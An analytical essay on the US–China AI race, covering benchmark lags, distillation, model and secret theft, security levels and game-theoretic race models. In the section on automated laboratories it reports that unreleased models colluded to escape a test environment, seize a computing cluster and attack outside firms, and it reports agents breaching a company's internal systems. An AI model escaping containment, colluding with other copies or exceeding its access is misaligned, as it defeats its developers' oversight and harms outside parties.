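The table follows the lag from the start of 2025. For 2026 it uses CAISI's result for DeepSeek, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and an estimate for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

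| Chinese model | American model at about the same level | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Alibaba's Qwen3, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
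| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 5 months | scaling01 |

The lag doubled in the second half of 2025 because the best Chinese score stayed at about 145 while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. It then shrank again as new Chinese models came out, and in July 2026 it was about the same as in January 2025. Starting the series in December 2025 would therefore give the impression that China is catching up quickly.

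The estimate for Kimi K3 is also quite uncertain. Its score of 155.5 has a 90 per cent interval from 154 to 158, a range equal to nearly four months of progress. On a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3 particularly well. Another blogger, thezvi, wrote in *On Kimi K3* that he thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", meaning that each month contained more progress.

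Forecasts based on these trends have been poor. In July, scaling01 found that Google was behind the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index and that its trend also looked poor. Three months later, Google was almost back at the top of Epoch AI's index.

### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the last. From January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three in an October 2025 analysis, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

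They also report an average gap of 8 points, which doesn't fit a four-month lag well, since a gain of 8 points normally takes seven months. Which models are matched probably explains part of the difference. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026. The closed GPT-5 had scored slightly less eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro slightly more five months earlier.

An increase in the lag from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported a longer lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity alone.

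Business decisions affect this lag too. Meta has moved away from publishing its best models, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai followed, open models would fall further behind even though no developer had become less capable.

### What the scores can hide

Easy tests make rivals look closer than they are. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time, a lead of 43 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves a task 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should lead by less than 3 points, because it can't score above 100 per cent.

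In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's far more capable Claude Mythos Preview varies by test. On a high-school mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and Mythos Preview 95. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.

Developers also can't train for PortBench, because they have never seen it. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for itself suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in 30 of the 35 results Moonshot published, but Moonshot left out cybersecurity and the hardest mathematics. Early results on difficult mathematics then put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot may have concentrated on coding and agent tasks because customers pay for them, so these results don't show that it cheated.

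Many headlines give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from an average of 10–15 per cent over the previous year to 6 per cent in June 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent by October.

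Percentage gaps between models' scores are hard to interpret unless a score of zero means no capability. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 is about 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5, which scored 160 and came out five weeks earlier. That gap corresponds to about four months of progress. GPT-4 is only 21 per cent below Fable 5, although they were released more than three years apart.

Public scores also leave out models that developers use only internally. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners received it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, probably a smaller related model, on 9 June. For over three months, comparisons of public models left out a model that Anthropic's researchers could already use. If the leader waits three months before a release and the follower waits one, the true lag is two months longer than the public one. The follower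 may also withhold good models, and Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have begun to do so. But scaling01 expects that, on balance, public scores understate the American lead, partly because American companies do more safety testing before release.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The wait until the follower reaches the leader's current level can be much longer. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Kimi K3 was five months behind by the usual backward-looking measure, so the choice of measure makes a large difference to a forecast.

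### Publications, staff and suppliers

Researchers at Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, and rivals soon used all three. Leaders also learn from followers' papers, as they have from DeepSeek's, so publication keeps developers close without necessarily favouring whoever is behind.

It also can't remove the lag altogether. Epoch AI points out that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Subtracting those three months from a lag of four to eight months leaves only one to five months in which the follower worked out what the leader did or found something equally good. That is very fast by the standards of the chemical and machinery firms that Mansfield studied.

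Hiring probably does more to explain why American companies have stayed close to each other than why Chinese companies have stayed close to them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. After a large hiring spree, Meta released Muse Spark, which was within 3 points of GPT-5.5. But Meta also has a lot of compute, so it's hard to say how much the new staff contributed.

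Rivals also share suppliers. Chinese developers train many of their models on American chips, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint congressional report that American firms also help supply training data for Chinese models.

Open weights let a developer start from a competitor's finished model. This helps explain why China has several strong developers instead of one, but it can't fully explain why their models are close to the best American ones, whose weights are secret. Epoch AI's simpler explanation is that China's disadvantage in compute probably hasn't grown much, so its disadvantage in capability hasn't either. But Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening.

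### How much distillation explains

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80 per cent, the largest of these scored 73 per cent and the smallest 29. Other experiments suggest that distillation can make training several times cheaper, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows but does not close a tenfold gap in compute.

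Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. It says that Chinese developers created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too. The accusation against Moonshot came up again in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), when Kimi K3 appeared. In November the House committee's report concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

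Anthropic supports its case with Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" for the country's developers. These are good reasons to believe distillation happens, but they don't show how much it has contributed to China's progress. The American companies hold the account records, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

Distillation also can't easily supply everything. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error. A developer must build the training tasks for that itself. Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, which scaling01 considered a possible sign of large-scale distillation. But he thought this evidence was weak, because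 the same pattern could come from training for the index or from the general ease of following a known path.

Cybersecurity offers a partial test of whether distillation is the main source of Chinese progress. American companies block many dangerous requests, so Chinese developers can't copy those answers, and models built mainly through distillation should be unusually weak in this area. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. That fits the prediction, though the result is preliminary and rests on a small set of tests. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit, because it was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity.

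The countermeasures may be more informative. The White House published a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal and to help American developers share information about them. The House committee's report also recommends information sharing and penalties. If these measures work and distillation matters a great deal, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. But the new limits on renting American chips began the same month, so a longer lag wouldn't show which of the two policies had caused it.

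### What to expect if research speeds up

The record allows a rough estimate of how strong copying has been. In Gan's constant-speed formula, the gap stays constant when copying makes up the whole difference between the two sides' own research:

δG = v − a

The leader's speed v is about 14 points a year, so the average seven-month lag corresponds to a gap G of about 8 points. If the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed, a is 7 and δ is 7/8 a year, or about 7 per cent a month. At a third of the leader's speed, δ is nearly 10 per cent a month. These estimates from benchmark scores are encouragingly similar to Gan's figure of 10.6 per cent, which came from expert judgements about catch-up times, although a is still a guess.

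This is strong diffusion. Without it, a follower at half the leader's speed would fall another six months behind every year. But diffusion only had to offset the research speeds of 2023 to 2026, and the formula gives quite different results if AI makes research faster. The table starts with a follower at half the leader's speed and shows where the gap and the lag would settle, depending on which speeds double.

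| What doubles | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 points | 7 months |
| Both sides' research and the rate of copying | 8 points | 3.4 months |
| Both sides' research | 16 points | 7 months |
| Only the leader's research | 24 points | 10 months |

If imitation keeps rivals together, the result should look like the second row, where copying speeds up along with research and the lag in months shrinks. On the compounding view, the gap in points should grow, while the lag in months stays the same if both sides automate equally and grows if the leader automates more. If neither force is always the stronger, any of these could happen, depending on how much AI speeds up copying relative to original research.

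The Chinese lag fell from eight months to five or six in the first half of 2026, and in that respect the data most resembled the second row. But the leaders' progress had not clearly accelerated. Fable 5's score of 160 in June was close to the earlier trend, so the shorter lag may have come from better Chinese research or a well-timed release rather than faster copying.

If we extend the 14-point trend from GPT-5, the best model in November 2026 should have scored about 168. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of that trend. If the leaders keep up this faster pace and Chinese developers stay six months behind, the gap in points will grow, as in the third row. But one record score is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and Kimi K3 isn't a fair comparison because it is four months older than Fable 5.2.

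In April, Epoch AI described the advantage from automated research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expects the advantage to grow, and warned that companies with more chips will be able to run more automated researchers. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stays the same.

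## What the theft of models and research secrets does to a lead

A follower that steals the leader's best model can close the gap at once, however much compute and research the leader used to open it. How long the gap stays closed depends on what the follower took. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the methods behind it. A follower that steals the weights can run the model straight away, while one that steals only the methods must still train a model, but can use them to improve every later model it trains.

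When the leader has a permanent advantage, the gap D changes according to dD/dt = φ + sD, where φ is the amount that the leader's better research adds to the gap each year. Stealing model weights reduces D, while stealing research secrets reduces φ.

### A 12-month lag before and after a theft

Suppose that a follower is 12 months behind, works at half the leader's speed when both have equally good models, and learns nothing from the leader by legal means. It then steals the leader's latest weights, and its lag drops to zero. In each month after that, the leader makes a month's progress and the follower makes half a month's. The lag is back to 12 months after two years. If the follower's research runs at a fraction ρ of the leader's speed, the lag t months after the theft is

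(1 − ρ)t

The theft alone can't put the follower ahead. With 14 per cent of the leader's compute, the follower would work at 37 per cent of the leader's pace under Gan's square-root rule, and the 12-month lag would return 19 months after the theft. At 80 per cent of the leader's pace, the lag would take five years to return.

If the follower instead steals research secrets that raise its speed from 50 to 70 per cent of the leader's, its lag keeps growing, but more slowly.

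| What the follower steals | Lag after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| Weights | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| Secrets | 15.6 months | 19.2 months | 30 months |
| Both | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 18 months |

The secrets take five years to become as useful as the weights, and few secrets stay useful that long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays useful its shelf life, which ends when someone else discovers the same thing or a better method replaces it. They expect some advantages to last only weeks and others years. If these secrets became worthless after 18 months, they would have saved the follower 3.6 months in total.

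Secrets look better if the follower also copies by legal means. Suppose copying had held the lag steady at 12 months. After a theft of weights, the lag at first grows again by the same half month per month, then grows more slowly as the follower again has something to copy. It reaches six months after about 17 months and eventually returns to 12. Stealing secrets instead lowers the level where the lag settles from 12 months to 7.2. If the secrets remain useful, they become a better theft than the weights after two and a half years.

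A single theft matters most if leads compound. If a theft removes a gap D₀, its effect after time t is D₀eˢᵗ, so the effect fades or grows just as the gap would have. With Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6 per cent a month, half the effect disappears in six and a half months. With no copying, p at 1.5 and capability doubling every year, the effect on a small logarithmic gap doubles about every two years. Anyone who expects small leads to become decisive should also expect one successful theft to change the outcome.

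### What limits the gain

A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. If it has a seventh of the leader's compute, it can run a seventh as many copies of the same model. That might be enough for a few important tasks, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's software, but its automated research staff would still be much smaller than the leader's.

A shortage of chips also limits what a thief gains from stolen secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms roughly triple effective compute each year, so the same chips do about three times as much. A follower that is a year behind in algorithms and has a seventh of the leader's chips has only about a twenty-first of its effective compute. Stealing the missing year of algorithms would raise that only to a seventh. A thief with too few chips could sell the secrets to someone with more.

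Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. This is evidence that good algorithms are valuable, but DeepSeek developed many of its own, so its success isn't evidence about theft. The low training cost DeepSeek published also leaves out its earlier research and experiments.

A rival that steals a model doesn't get its developers' knowledge of how they prepared the data, which methods failed and how to run the model cheaply. An expert can work out some of the methods from the weights, but training a successor takes much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of how much a method can matter. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have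 made every later model of its own more useful, even without stealing a model.

Stolen models also go out of date, and this happens sooner when progress is faster. If a thief needs two months to get a stolen model working and capability doubles every year, the leader's model will be only 12 per cent more capable than the stolen one by then. If capability doubles every month, it will be four times as capable.

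The earlier p = 2 example gives a more extreme result. At time 0.8 the leader has a capability of 9.17, which is 1.83 times the follower's. Suppose the follower steals the leader's model at that moment but needs 18 days to put it to use. By then the leader has reached 16.9, which is 1.85 times the capability of the stolen model. The theft has cut the lag from 33 days to 18, but the follower is still about as far behind in capability as when it stole the model. Without the theft, the ratio would have been 2.5.

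Lasting access therefore helps a follower more than a single theft. A follower that works at half the leader's speed but steals the leader's latest weights every 12 months is never more than six months behind, and is three months behind on average. If it steals them every two months, its average lag is two weeks.

### How well developers protect their models

The usual security scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues.

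| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

No leading developer states publicly which level it has reached, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. But the Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in August 2026 that well-resourced state attackers can currently steal model weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. If that is right, the companies are below level 4. This is an expert judgement, as IFP doesn't give evidence about particular companies, and some may be better protected than others.

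Few people claim that anyone has reached level 5. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach it, and the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026. IFP cites RAND estimates that a pilot data centre for running models at level 4 or 5 would cost $37–50 million, and an enterprise-scale one $277–345 million. Leading developers could easily afford either.

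Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five security levels for secrets, separate from those for weights, based partly on a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025. The experts rated threats that involve people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Employees can also leak secrets by accident, because even a very valuable idea can be simple enough to pass on in casual conversation, as the central idea of the transformer is.

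According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, most leading developers may already have the measures for the two lowest of these levels and could probably start on the third now. The top two would change how researchers work. They could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel, and researchers would see only the parts of a project they need.

Strict security would also reduce the lead, because it would slow the leader's research. If research becomes 10 per cent slower, the leader loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. For a leader that is 12 months ahead and would lose the whole lead in a theft, the measures are worth it if they reduce the yearly chance of a theft by more than 10 percentage points. With a lead of only four months, the reduction would have to be more than 30 points. So two companies that are almost level have much less reason to accept strict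 security than a country with a long lead, even though their weak security puts the country's lead at risk.

### Documented cases

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, former Google engineer Linwei Ding took thousands of pages about the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train large models (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He began taking them in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The charges concerned these secrets, not model weights.

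In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. He upheld the trade-secret convictions. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

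Ding was sentenced in September to one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone had used the documents successfully, so we can't tell from the verdict whether the theft helped a Chinese developer move faster.

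In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A recording of a meeting could contain research secrets, but the criminal complaint doesn't allege a motive.

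Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and is due to stand trial on 20 January 2027. He isn't charged with espionage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a judge approved his release on a $1 million bond in late November. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had found no new evidence of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

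In an intrusion that came to light in October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic says the information came only from its IT, sales and personnel systems, and that the agents did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations.

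Cathedral itself reported the intrusion to Anthropic. Anthropic says it had already noticed some of the activity, and it accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral says it followed normal research standards. As far as is publicly known, nobody faces criminal charges. Neither company has reported a theft of research secrets, although a hostile intruder might look for them in meeting transcripts and internal messages.

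Nobody is known to have taken weights in any of these cases. But most publicly known cases involve thieves who got caught or intruders who came forward, so a successful theft by a foreign intelligence agency would probably not be among them.

The lags between public models are some indirect evidence that no Chinese developer has stolen and released the best American model. Such a release would have cut the developer's lag to almost nothing, and the shortest lag that Epoch AI found was four months. A government could still have a stolen model and be using it in secret. It might also be waiting to steal one, since a theft that exposes its access could prevent it from stealing a much better model later.

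### Whether automated laboratories will leak less

Some people who expect leads to compound also expect leaks to become rarer once AI does most of the research, because fewer people would know the secrets. If 1,000 people know the important secrets and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 86 per cent. With 50 people, it is under 10 per cent.

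The calculation assumes that the AI systems doing the research won't leak secrets, which is far from certain. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside companies. They weren't working for a rival, but the incident shows that a developer can lose control of AI systems inside its own network. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so a trick that makes one copy reveal secrets may work on all the others, whereas 1,000 people would rarely all fail in the same way.

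The leader could also use its better AI to defend its network. IFP estimates that AI's skill at cyber operations doubles about every five months and that Chinese models are about eight months behind. The leader's AI would then be about three times as capable as the follower's. If skill doubled every month instead and the lag stayed at eight months, the leader's AI would be 256 times as capable. So the faster AI improves, the larger the defender's advantage could be, provided the lag doesn't shrink.

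But an attacker needs only one weakness, while the defender has to find and fix all of them, including those in other companies' software. Repairs take time even after AI finds the problem. The follower's spies may also use the leader's public models, and Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would have AI as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left American defenders about four months to prepare.

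Each theft also becomes more valuable as AI takes over research. Today a stolen model can assist the follower's staff, but a model that can do all the research would do the work of a whole research department. IFP expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing such weights for this reason. In Gan's model, using the leader's models instead of its own speeds up the follower's research only slightly at first, but more than fourfold later. Stolen weights therefore reduce φ as well as D late in the race.

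Automation may make thefts rarer but more damaging. It would bring much of a laboratory's know-how into one place, where it is easier to protect but a successful thief can take more at once.

The leader may be most exposed shortly before AI research is fully automated, when its models already do most of the research but hundreds of people still know how those models work. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks needed for the highest levels of security could take years to prepare, so a developer that waits until automation is complete may spend its first years of automated research without them.

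## Whether a follower tries harder or gives up

The growth equations for a lead treat each side's effort as fixed, but companies and governments consider their rival's position when they decide how much to spend on research. A follower might spend more to catch up, or it might conclude that it can't win and spend less. A leader without a serious rival can also reduce its effort.

Economists study these choices in models of patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares these races to a running race. Running is painful, so a runner who starts well behind an equally good rival may not try, and the rival can then win at an easy pace.

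### How a small lead can make the follower quit

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, two firms pay the same amount per month for research, but one starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to profit, but if both stay in until the discovery, both lose money on average.

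The follower then quits immediately, however small the leader's head start. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain so much experience that it should continue whatever its rival did. From then on, the follower could only lose money by staying. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become more likely than the leader to win.

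This result needs a winner that takes everything, a race too expensive for two, and a follower that can't overtake the leader in experience.

### A small race with numbers

Fudenberg and colleagues also let firms choose their speed. Suppose the prize is worth 100. Each period, a firm can stop, walk one step at a cost of 8, or sprint two steps at a cost of 20, and it doesn't see its rival's choice until the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the firm that got further wins, and a tie gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning. The leader has two steps left.

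| Follower's position | Follower's choice | Leader's choice | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Sprints | Sprints | 50% |
| One step behind | Gives up 94% of the time, otherwise sprints | Walks two-thirds of the time, otherwise sprints | 2% |
| Two steps behind | Gives up | Walks | 0% |

When the follower is one step behind, sprinting helps only if the leader walks. That puts both one step from the finish, where each can expect a profit of 30 from a final sprint (half the prize minus 20). Since the leader walks two-thirds of the time, the follower's first sprint brings in 20 on average, which is what it costs. The leader can guarantee itself 80 by sprinting. If it walks, it gets 84 when the follower gives up but only 22 on average when the follower sprints, so even a 6 per cent chance that the follower sprints is enough to keep the leader from walking every time.

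If a follower two steps behind sprinted, it would still be one step behind, where its expected profit is zero, so it would never recover the 20 it spent on sprinting. The leader therefore walks to the finish in two periods, whereas level rivals would have finished in one. A one-step lead turns an even contest into one that the leader almost always wins, even though neither firm learns faster as it advances.

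### What keeps a follower in the race

A follower has more reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader. Suppose research has two stages, such as finding a new method and then turning it into a product. A follower with less experience might find the method first by luck, and the former leader might then quit. Fudenberg and colleagues show that both firms may compete in the first stage even when the whole race is too expensive for two.

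Secrecy can have the same effect. In the small race, a follower one step behind has a chance only because the leader can't see its sprint until it is over. If firms could check on each other twice as often, a follower would compete only when it was at most half a step behind. If they could see each other's progress instantly, any lead would make the follower quit. An AI developer that hides its best internal model may therefore be harder to discourage, and may also discourage its rivals less.

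The follower may also want the prize more. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players take turns spending money on progress. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, but it isn't always the player that starts closer to the finish. The outcome also depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. In the version that Vickers works out, if both players are equally patient and speed rises with the square root of spending, a player that values the prize four times as much as its rival does can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up.

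### Which side works harder

When luck affects progress, a follower is less likely to quit, but it may still slow down. Vickers shows this in a tug-of-war model, where the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead. A player that works twice as hard completes stages twice as fast on average, but spends four times as much per month. The table gives the result when a player needs a four-stage lead to win, with effort scaled to equal 1 when the players are level.

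| Lead in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 99.5% |

The leader works harder than the follower at every gap, so its lead tends to grow. This makes s positive near parity in the equation dD/dt = sD, even though better technology doesn't speed up research. Discouragement can therefore make a lead compound without AI contributing to it. But the leader relaxes too, and at a lead of three stages the two players together complete stages at about a fourteenth of their rate when level.

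*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) reaches the same two conclusions in its main model. The leader makes the greater effort, and both sides try harder as the gap narrows. Under certain conditions, both conclusions also hold in a race with a finishing line. In Vickers's numerical example of such a race, a competitor with one stage left works at a rate of 0.67 if its rival also has one left, 0.38 if the rival has two and 0.17 if it has three.

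When rivals compete for a series of innovations instead of one prize, the follower can have the stronger incentive. Suppose the leader is one innovation ahead, and the next innovation will either put it two ahead or bring the follower level. If level rivals compete fiercely on price, they might earn 10 each, while a leader two innovations ahead earns 60 and its rival nothing. The leader then earns 50 more by winning the next innovation than by losing it, and the follower earns 10 more, so the leader will pay more for it and the gap grows. If competition is milder, level rivals might earn 40 each, while a leader two ahead earns 65 and its rival 5. Winning then adds 25 for the leader and 35 for the follower, so the follower pays more and catches up.

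The leader has more to gain whenever a wider gap raises the two firms' combined profits. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) similarly found that, in a model where both firms adjust their effort continuously, the gap tends to move in the direction that raises combined profits, although other effects can reverse this.

Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001) built a model of economic growth from many such contests. In their model, a follower has to match the leader's technology before it can pass it. Level rivals compete hardest, since even a small lead lets a firm escape a price war. Some imitation can speed up overall progress because it keeps bringing rivals back level. By the same logic, the AI frontier may advance fastest when the leading developers are close together.

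### Races that could end in disaster

AI developers may also race by spending less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known early model of this. In the model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk to everyone.

Take two developers that know each other's capability. Let the leader be ahead by Δ, and let s be its level of safety, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety costs a unit of capability in the race. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much the developers dislike each other's victory. To win, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if

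s − Δ > (1 − e)s

or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore can't afford more safety than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, it is 40 per cent. As the lead approaches zero, disaster becomes almost certain.

So the developers have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety when they are level, which is also when ordinary competitors work hardest. Both would choose more safety if neither could undercut the other. But in the model each chooses only once, so neither can slow down, see what the other does and then respond.

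*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very harmful. When one is clearly ahead, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing, since the pause gives the follower a chance to overtake. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. This pattern depends on the assumption that caution slows a state down. It also depends on how each state perceives the danger, and a follower that thinks the risk is exaggerated will race for longer.

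### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time. Both advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the frontier advances. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. This fits what the heads of two leading developers said in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

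If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of capability. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop as well. If the news arrives late, the firm that stopped is stuck behind a rival that is still advancing, and it is still exposed to the disaster. In one version, racing forever can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

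where λ is the yearly rate of disaster, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress and r is the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh use values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, which give a limit of 15 years. That is very long because the assumed danger is extreme: a rate of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. If the danger were lower, stopping would require faster detection.

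Faster detection doesn't always help if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the same values, the two can agree to stop at the same moment if a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to detect. If detection takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going and check whether the other has stopped, so both keep racing. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow quickly.

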